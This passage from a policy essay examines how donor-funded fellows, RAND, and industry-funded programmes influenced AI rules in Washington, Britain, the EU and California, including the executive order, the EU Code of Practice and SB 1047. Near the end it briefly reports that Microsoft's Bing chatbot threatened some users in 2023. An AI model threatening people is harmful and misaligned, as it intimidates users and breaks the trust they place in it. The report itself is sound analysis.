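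To prove intent under Carpenter and Moss's test, a researcher must show that the captor knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. Many donors say openly that they want stricter rules, but that is not enough. A donor who sincerely believes that a strict rule would save millions of lives is trying to serve the public, even if the belief is wrong. Under a strict reading, most sincere donors would not count as captors, and neither would any company executive who honestly thinks that light regulation is best for everyone. A researcher would need something like an email in which a funder admits that a well-informed public would reject the rule. It may be more sensible to ask only whether the donor deliberately brought about the change in policy. That would make capture possible to detect, but calling a policy captured would then imply much less blame.

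Another problem is that only a few binding rules on frontier models exist, whereas Bertrand and her colleagues had 14 years of federal rulemaking to study. A statistical study of so few rules would probably miss anything but an enormous effect. For now, the better method is to trace, for individual rules, who wrote which provision, who paid them, and what the provision would have said otherwise.

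## What donor-funded fellows and think tanks changed in Washington

In 2023, donors concerned about AI risk paid for fellows in the offices of senators who were writing AI bills. They also funded a think tank that helped write President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Grant records, job notices, leaked remarks and congressional letters show a good deal about how these people gained access to government but much less about what the access changed, partly because Congress passed hardly any of the rules in question.

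### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications from people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. It offered fellows training and a full salary for six or 12 months at a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The likely duties of fellows in Congress included "drafting legislation".

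Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the project. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he traced the idea to his time at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Many people who wanted to work there knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the first class of fellows, and in 2022 the programme became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

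Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) explains the process for the 2027 class:

1. Horizon chooses the fellows, using written questions, interviews, reference checks and a paid work test.
2. It trains them part-time from January to March.
3. Fellows decide which offices to approach, with introductions from Horizon, and the offices decide whom to accept.
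4. Horizon pays the salary, and the host office directs the work.

The donors' influence probably comes mostly from how fellows are chosen and from paying their salaries. A senator can turn down any fellow, but only Horizon decides which candidates to offer. An office can also take on a free AI expert more easily than a housing expert it would have to pay.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outsiders pay people who work in government, as Politico explained in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, its October 2023 investigation of the Horizon fellowship. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, used the same law while working in the Biden White House to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the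 government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for his work, unlike that of Horizon fellows, which donors pay for. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Donald Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts.

Horizon has grown quickly. By January 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows, and it was training and placing another 35 that year, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). TechCongress, an older programme that also sends technologists to Congress, placed 15 in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 in 2023. The 2027 class will earn $130,000, and a new grade of senior fellow will earn at least $190,000. Horizon says more than 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in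 policy and government. It has also started a rapid-response fellowship that places experienced people in the executive branch as soon as possible.

Fellows have been placed with both parties. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon no longer depends on a single donor. Tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy technology donors, so the total does not show how many people fund the programme.

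### What Politico reported in 2023

Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three chief allies of then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. At least two fellows appeared in photographs of a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

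The details of the fellows' work are less dramatic than the list of names suggests. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity and, according to his office, had little involvement in AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes money for AI research. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow. Rounds's office did not reply. Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, which would have been more useful to know than anything the other offices said.

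Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that donor-funded experts would help bring in licensing rules that only a few companies could afford to follow. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources and so give start-ups an advantage. Either could be right, depending on which developers would need a licence.

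Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests, or draft legislation from which those funders could gain. The first rule is clear but sweeping, since it would keep a fellow paid by a health foundation from working on health policy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the more modest demand that offices fully disclose where their fellows come from.

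Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold a particular worldview.

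The two accounts are compatible, because being interested in a risk is different from believing that it is large. But a programme that recruits people interested in a risk will partly select for people who believe it is large. Horizon's fellows do vary in their views and backgrounds. Some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation, according to the Washington Examiner. One helped to run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests.

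### The fellows that AI companies helped to pay for

AI companies were helping to fund fellows in some of the same offices. In July 2023 Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft and OpenAI, had dinner with the head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for 50 years. Mundie suggested a special group of AI fellows for Congress and then asked friends at AI companies for money. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the funding. Six fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly.

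AAAS defended its programme much as Horizon had, saying that funders had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellow worked. Stretton found this no more convincing, and said most people would object if Bank of America funded staff on the Banking Committee. The companies have the plainer conflict of interest, but the safeguard is the same, so anyone who accepts it for one programme needs a reason to reject it for the other.

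Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was one of the six. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) shows how urgently AAAS was recruiting: an interview on 15 August 2023, an offer three days later and a flight to Washington on 30 August. Wagstaff analysed AI bills for Senator Kelly, met companies and constituents, and developed ideas for new legislation. One idea became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have the Commerce Department run a national campaign to teach people what AI can and cannot do. Kelly and Rounds introduced it in July 2024. It did not pass, and its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025 as part of a larger education bill.

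Unlike Politico's report on Horizon, Wagstaff's account connects an outside-funded fellow to a particular bill. The bill would cost AI companies little, so a suspicious reader could see their influence in it. The bill is also what one might expect from a scientist who later advised a university library on AI.

When reporters asked about conflicts of interest, Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that AAAS and TechCongress fund similar fellowships. But Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 for its AI fellows. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* also lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which has paid for technology staff in the executive branch. The sums are small, but a senator who wants a technical fellow from another programme may still get one whom Horizon's donors helped to fund.

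All these programmes exist because Congress has so few technical staff. It once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports before Congress closed it in 1995. By the end, the office cost $22 million a year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, told Bordelon that when he was a congressional aide, he found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions about a cybersecurity bill, so he asked a large technology company. Aides still depend on companies for information. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen of them to Austin in 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google and Nvidia.

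At the pay offered for 2027, a class of 35 Horizon fellows would cost about $5 million a year in salaries and stipends, while Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025. A fellow may well have more influence than a lobbyist who costs the same, as Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict. But Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that fellows usually leave Congress within a year or two, and that Congress could hire its own experts.

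### RAND and the executive order

RAND, one of the oldest American think tanks, was more directly involved in writing policy. Matheny became its chief executive after leaving the White House in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October. Matheny could decide how to spend all $26 million. Smaller gifts followed, including $2.5 million listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025).

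In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said this was because the plan was not final. In September he gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations. The next month, according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week".

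Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for the section on AI safety. Senator Ted Cruz cited the report in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and said the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony. Cruz was then the committee's senior Republican and a fierce critic of the order, and his letter also accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media. Still, the six matches are easy to check because both the order and the testimony are public. The matches could mean that the White House followed Alstott's advice, or that he recommended to the Senate what he was already helping the White House write.

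RAND said it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described this as its ordinary work of researching important subjects and sharing the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). An AI researcher quoted by Politico, in a passage reproduced by the commentary site Liberty Nation, thought RAND had instead become an "influence operation" because it had proposed key provisions itself rather than helping officials carry out their own priorities. RAND both informed policy and wrote it, by Hauser's distinction between the two.

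The best-known provision in the safety section required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computing at the time. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, which reflected the fear that AI could help someone design a pathogen. RAND and its donors shared that fear, but so did many biosecurity specialists with no connection to them.

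A duty to report is much weaker than a licence, because a company can report its model and carry on. Matheny had also recommended licensing to Congress, so the order did not include the strictest rule RAND's leaders wanted, even though RAND had unusual access.

Some RAND employees were uneasy. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of a staff meeting about RAND's AI work. Bordelon did not find it particularly unusual for officials to move to a think tank and keep advising their old colleagues. He was more concerned about their connection to an ideological movement with so much money. He understood that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the area of study, but he found that think-tank staff who doubted the focus on existential risk were reluctant to say so publicly.

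Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House before the 2023 grants, so the grants cannot explain how they came to know the officials who wrote the order. The grants could have paid for the staff and research behind RAND's recommendations. RAND says its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions, and none of these accounts shows that Open Philanthropy asked for a particular provision.

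### Questions about the AI Safety Institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was responsible for setting up a US AI Safety Institute to develop tests and guidance for advanced models. On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told aides to the House Science Committee that the agency planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, but did not mention any competition for the money. *Politico*'s *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quoted two unnamed people who said RAND was one of the groups.

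Congress noticed within weeks that RAND might receive a grant, whether or not its connections were the reason. On 14 December, six of the committee's leaders, three from each party, wrote to NIST to complain about the lack of transparency. They said that outside groups' research on AI safety often failed to provide evidence for its claims, and they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not decided anything.

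The Republican Jay Obernolte was one of the six, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act, which includes money for the institute's successor. In 2023 he evidently objected to how NIST chose its partners and judged their research, rather than to public money for testing AI.

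### What became binding

Wagstaff summarises the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024 as "No AI regulation action". That Congress passed AI provisions on subjects such as aerial refuelling, airport efficiency and nuclear inspections, but none of them regulated AI developers. The main proposals later had mixed outcomes.

| Proposal | Connection to fellows or RAND | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers of advanced AI | Alstott and Matheny supported licensing; Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow | Congress never passed it |
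| Reports on models above 10^26 operations | RAND staff helped to draft the safety section | Began under the 2023 order; ended with its revocation |
| US AI Safety Institute | Created under the same order | Survives under a new name |
| National campaign on AI literacy | Wagstaff developed the idea in Kelly's office | Introduced in 2024 and 2025; not law by early 2026 |
| Priority for American buyers of advanced chips (GAIN AI Act) | Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, had hosted a Horizon fellow | In the Senate's 2025 defence bill; Congress left it out of the final law |

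Of the proposals that failed, licensing is the most revealing. RAND's leaders and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted it, although Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it. Two prominent senators had a plan for it, and one of them had a donor-funded fellow. If the network had captured Congress in 2023, the results would likely have shown up here.

The executive order lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not finished it. A statute would have been much harder to undo. Trump replaced the order with an AI Action Plan and a series of executive orders, which BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) describes as part of the administration's new approach to AI.

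Other parts of the work outlasted the order. In June 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still has no secure basis in law, and the American Action Forum describes a bill that would direct NIST to establish such a centre. The threshold of 10^26 operations reappeared in California's SB 53. People from these networks also continued to work in or with government after the change of president, as Haas would have expected. Participants in a 2025 Horizon workshop have since worked at or with the White House science office and the renamed centre, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

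The network may have had more success with controls on selling advanced chips to China. Matheny said RAND's analyses had informed new controls, and Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects of Biden's policy. Horizon has publicised two fellows' work on export controls, one of them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both later received offers to stay in government. But many national security officials wanted the controls for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe. The Trump administration later rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports, even though Anthropic had urged it to keep the controls.

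Congress has acted on at least one present harm from AI, despite the complaint that attention to catastrophic risk crowds such harms out. In January 2026, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in its tracker of selected federal AI bills. The act makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a request. Attention to catastrophic risk may still have taken time that Congress could have spent on bias or privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that Congress gives a technology issue only one burst of attention. If he is right, the 2023 debate over licensing may have used up some of that attention without producing a law for either side.

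### How much difference a fellow makes

Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner identified a provision that a Horizon fellow had written. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped with the GAIN AI Act. Even Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the programme to donors, says it is too early to judge confidently how the fellowship affects fellows' careers.

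Many congressional offices ask for a fellow and do not get one, and these could be compared with the offices that do. Wagstaff recalls about 90 openings for 36 AAAS congressional fellows, and TechCongress received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. But fellows choose among their offers, and someone who cares about AI will naturally choose a senator who is already working on it. That senator would probably introduce more AI bills than the others even without the fellow's help.

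A better comparison would follow each office before, during and after a fellowship, and match it with an office the same fellow nearly chose. If the office's bills moved closer to the positions in the fellow's earlier writings while the matched office's bills did not, the fellow probably had some effect. The researcher would need the fellows' lists of offers, which would probably have to come from the fellowship programmes.

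## Expert bodies and sponsored bills in Britain, the EU and California

Congress passed almost none of the AI rules that fellows and think tanks worked on in 2023. Experts had more success elsewhere. Britain hired them to test models, and the EU asked them to write the details of a law. California's legislature passed a bill sponsored by advocacy groups, but the governor vetoed it and turned to different experts.

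| Experts | Who chose them | Who paid them | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI taskforce | Ministers and officials | The science department | Which dangers to test for, but nothing binding on companies |
| Chairs of the EU's Code of Practice | The European AI Office | Their own employers, since the role was unpaid | The wording of a voluntary code, which the Commission could reject |
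| Sponsors of California's SB 1047 | Their own organisations | Private donors | Nothing formally, though they could propose text to a senator |
| California's working group | The governor | The universities and think tank that employed its leaders | Nothing, because it only gave advice |

### Britain's taskforce

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of backing, according to UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023). Its chair, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, reported to both Sunak and the science secretary. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), when Hogarth arrived in June, he joined a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants with only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who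 had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the team's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. That total had reached 150 years by the end of October, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *second progress report* (2023).

Many of the taskforce's recruits and partners came from the same small network. Some researchers had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Those two nonprofits were also among the taskforce's first partners, along with ARC Evals, which tests models for catastrophic risks, and Jeff Alstott's team at RAND. Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and the Center for AI Safety had therefore helped build some of the expertise Britain was now using.

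But the taskforce included people from outside the network. Three of the first seven members of its advisory board were national security officials, one of them the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A fourth member was a family doctor. The two AI researchers were Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as intended. The taskforce also brought in the Collective Intelligence Project to develop tests of social effects, and later hired Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms. The first board had no consumer advocate, trade unionist or civil rights lawyer.

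Taxpayers funded the taskforce, whereas donors pay Horizon's fellows in Washington. The taskforce was part of the science department, so the Treasury controlled its spending, the department's conflict-of-interest policy covered its appointments, and ministers answered to Parliament for it.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and reported having more than 30 technical researchers the following year. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers could make this change without asking Parliament because no statute defined the institute's purpose. The change showed that elected politicians controlled the institute, but it also moved its work further from the harms that critics of the donor-funded network think governments neglect.

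For the same reason, the institute cannot demand access to a model or stop a company from releasing one. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised "deep model access" in 2023. Hogarth wanted a neutral body to do the testing so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". But a body that depends on companies' promises has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A statute could end this dependence. Birhane and colleagues listed the British government's planned AI bill as delayed in May 2026.

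Britain had no binding rule, so there was no draft to compare with a final text. The experts had influence mostly by deciding which AI abilities the government should measure and treat as dangerous. This gave them power to set the agenda, and Parliament never voted on how they should use it.

### The unpaid chairs of the EU's code

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves most of the method to a Code of Practice. The European AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, invited independent experts to chair four working groups and turn everyone else's comments into successive drafts of the code (*Call for Expression of Interest*, 2024). Chairs would be unpaid, and had to declare their interests and have none that could affect their impartiality.

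The office chose 13 people, including Bengio, the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford (Kroet, 2024, *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*). The week before the announcement, three MEPs from different parties had asked how the Commission was selecting the chairs, and they had not received an answer when work began.

The chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid and worked part of every week for months, which suits people whose employers will cover their time. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names nine of them for the final chapter on safety and security. One was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that Open Philanthropy has funded. Another was Rajkumar, the only researcher from the British science department. Bengio had also advised the British taskforce. These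 overlaps show how few people governments were drawing on, though they don't show that anyone slanted the text.

The chairs could write the Code but not adopt it. The AI Office and a board of member states' representatives would judge whether it was adequate, and the Commission could then approve it or write its own common rules. Companies could decline to sign and prove in another way that they were complying with the Act. The process did not include a vote in the European Parliament.

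### Who could talk to the drafters

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that make general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that these workshops had reached their fourth round by late March 2025. Civil society groups had their only workshop that month, after the third draft had come out. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said officials told the groups there that only minor changes were still possible.

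She was speaking to the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which investigated the Commission together and accused it of giving industry privileged access. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops. Other participants joined crowded online meetings where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the company workshops with everyone, but the investigation's sources said they never received them.

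The groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. The consultants organised meetings and, according to sources, reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the two groups planned to take the matter to the European Ombudswoman.

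Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of its sources are anonymous. But the AI Office's own plan confirms the central fact, that companies had separate access to the drafters. The office's reason was that the Code was mainly for these companies. Google complained in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". They were outnumbered, but a few hours with the drafters probably gives a company more influence than a vote on which question to ask.

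Some people in the donor-funded network also complained that the Commission was favouring big companies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told the investigators that the Commission's wish to be friendly to business was disproportionately helping the largest technology companies. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had just retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. Such complaints are hard to explain if donors had captured the drafting.

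### Fundamental rights between the drafts

The Code's list of risks determined what companies would have to look for. The AI Office supplied a first proposal, and a working group chaired by the Austrian researcher Matthias Samwald developed it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) made the crowding-out complaint about the first draft, objecting that it neglected existing harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

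The third draft, in March 2025, was worse from CDT's point of view. Companies would always have to assess four risks:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
- large cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reported that discrimination had moved from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, which also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, freedom of expression and risks to democratic processes. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Bengio-led International AI Safety Report treated privacy and environmental damage as systemic risks.

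Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft argued, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be treated as an optional risk, and the next draft made it optional. This is better evidence than most accusations of capture offer, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because the drafters had a legal argument that could have led them to the same result. They read the Act as covering only risks that stem from a model's "high-impact capabilities", and even a weak model can discriminate.

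The Act's lead negotiators rejected this reading. In a public letter to the Commission, they argued that a risk can be systemic simply because many people use a model. The AI Office's call for participants partly supports them, since it paraphrases the legal definition as a list of alternatives, one of which is foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole". Carpenter's benchmark for capture, the intent of a statute, is unusually useful here because the legislators who negotiated the Act could say what they had intended. They said the third draft had moved away from that intent.

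The third draft favoured donors' priorities, since a company that signed it would have had to study loss of control but could often have ignored discrimination. However, companies asked for discrimination to come off the list, and nothing in these accounts suggests that donors did. Although the Code left donors' favourite risks at the top, it is a better example of companies getting rid of duties they disliked than of donors imposing their priorities.

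The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, restored part of what the rights groups had lost. The same four risks are still the only ones that every signatory must always assess, but signatories must also consider a wider list of possible risks and identify any others that are systemic for their model. CSET, the Georgetown centre, says this includes risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The company first judges which of these count, so a company that did not want to find discrimination could probably avoid finding it for a while.

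The third draft of the Code had softened several copyright duties into "reasonable efforts", but according to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, the final copyright chapter replaced "best efforts" wording with firm commitments. The final Code was more favourable to companies on publicity, requiring them to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances. CSET regretted this because it leaves outsiders little to examine. Birhane and colleagues describe the Code as diluted at every stage until human rights protections were optional, which fits the third draft better than the final version.

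Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights and copyright. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also reports a letter from a group of MEPs, including Benifei, about late changes that weakened public transparency and risk assessment. They asked how the Commission could defend a process in which most companies had reportedly seen the full final draft and the Parliament had not been consulted. A technology industry lobbyist called the code too prescriptive.

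The Commission and the member states' board later confirmed that the Code was adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral supported it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

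After finishing their work, the experts who wrote the risk chapters asked the Commission for many more AI Office staff and a new team to look ahead, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). They also asked it to raise the computing threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, which was 10^25 operations. A higher threshold would have taken some models out of the strictest rules, whereas a group trying to regulate as many models as possible would have asked for a lower one.

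### The scientific panel

The EU has since added a permanent group of advisers. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 experts with two-year terms. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on how to classify and test general-purpose models. They can also alert the office to a model that seems to pose a systemic risk, but the Commission decides how to respond.

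The rules for choosing the panel address some of the complaints about the Code's chairs. In its call for candidates, the European Commission (2025) aimed for one to three nationals of every member state, if suitable people applied, so that it would be harder for a single research community to fill the seats. Candidates also had to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models. This deals with the obvious conflict of interest, but a researcher whose institute depends on a foundation's grants could easily meet this condition.

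### SB 1047 and its sponsors

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by proposing its idea or text and campaigning for it, but a legislator has to introduce it. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action. The sponsorship was public, so nobody had to search grant records to learn that a donor-funded group had sponsored the bill.

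The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for making AI systems safer. When the company launched publicly in July 2024, critics of SB 1047 pointed out that a law requiring safety work could bring it customers. Hendrycks gave up his equity that month and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to free themselves of financial interests too. The criticism was fair, because the stake gave him a chance of private gain that most donor-funded advocates do not have, and it became widely known only after the state senate had passed the bill. But the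 stake is a poor explanation for the bill, because Hendrycks had been warning about catastrophic AI risk well before Gray Swan existed and kept supporting the bill after giving up his shares.

The bill became milder as it went through the legislature. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state office for frontier models, removed criminal penalties for developers that lied in their safety filings, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm had happened. Several of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. The bill still included a nine-member expert board, mostly appointed by the governor, that would have helped update which models the law covered. Both chambers passed this version.

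Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and wanted an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had several Democratic members of Congress. Its donor-funded sponsors had persuaded the state legislature to pass it, which was more than the network had achieved in Washington.

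### Evidence-based policy and the experts who asked for it

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of academics would help the state work out better rules. The group became California's working group on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who runs the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

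Li had recently written *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* with Bommasani and 15 others, which argued that drastic rules should have to meet a high standard of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of those 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that their article did not disclose. Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up. Another author was a vice-president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. The article's website added a note in October 2024 that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

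The criticism was of the article, not the working group's report. It is still relevant to the group because Newsom had rejected a bill whose sponsor had an interest in a safety company, then sought advice from someone with an interest in an AI company. Li's stake does not show that her view of the evidence was insincere, nor does Hendrycks's show that his support for SB 1047 was. Casper and colleagues also have connections, since David Krueger had worked with the British taskforce as it planned its research.

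Their main argument is that if a government demands strong evidence before it regulates at all, it may never collect that evidence. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a disaster may have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for strong evidence to delay rules for years.

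They conclude from this that governments should start with rules that produce information, such as duties to document risks and report incidents, and they list 15 goals of this kind. Such rules make sense even to someone who doubts that catastrophe is likely, because the information might confirm that doubt. The argument gives much weaker support for a licence or a ban. The two camps also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues had themselves called for incident reporting and a registry, though without saying what role regulators should play.

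In the EU's Code, by contrast, Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for systemic risks that cannot be fully assessed with the limited scientific data available, and ask companies to take into account where research seems to be heading.

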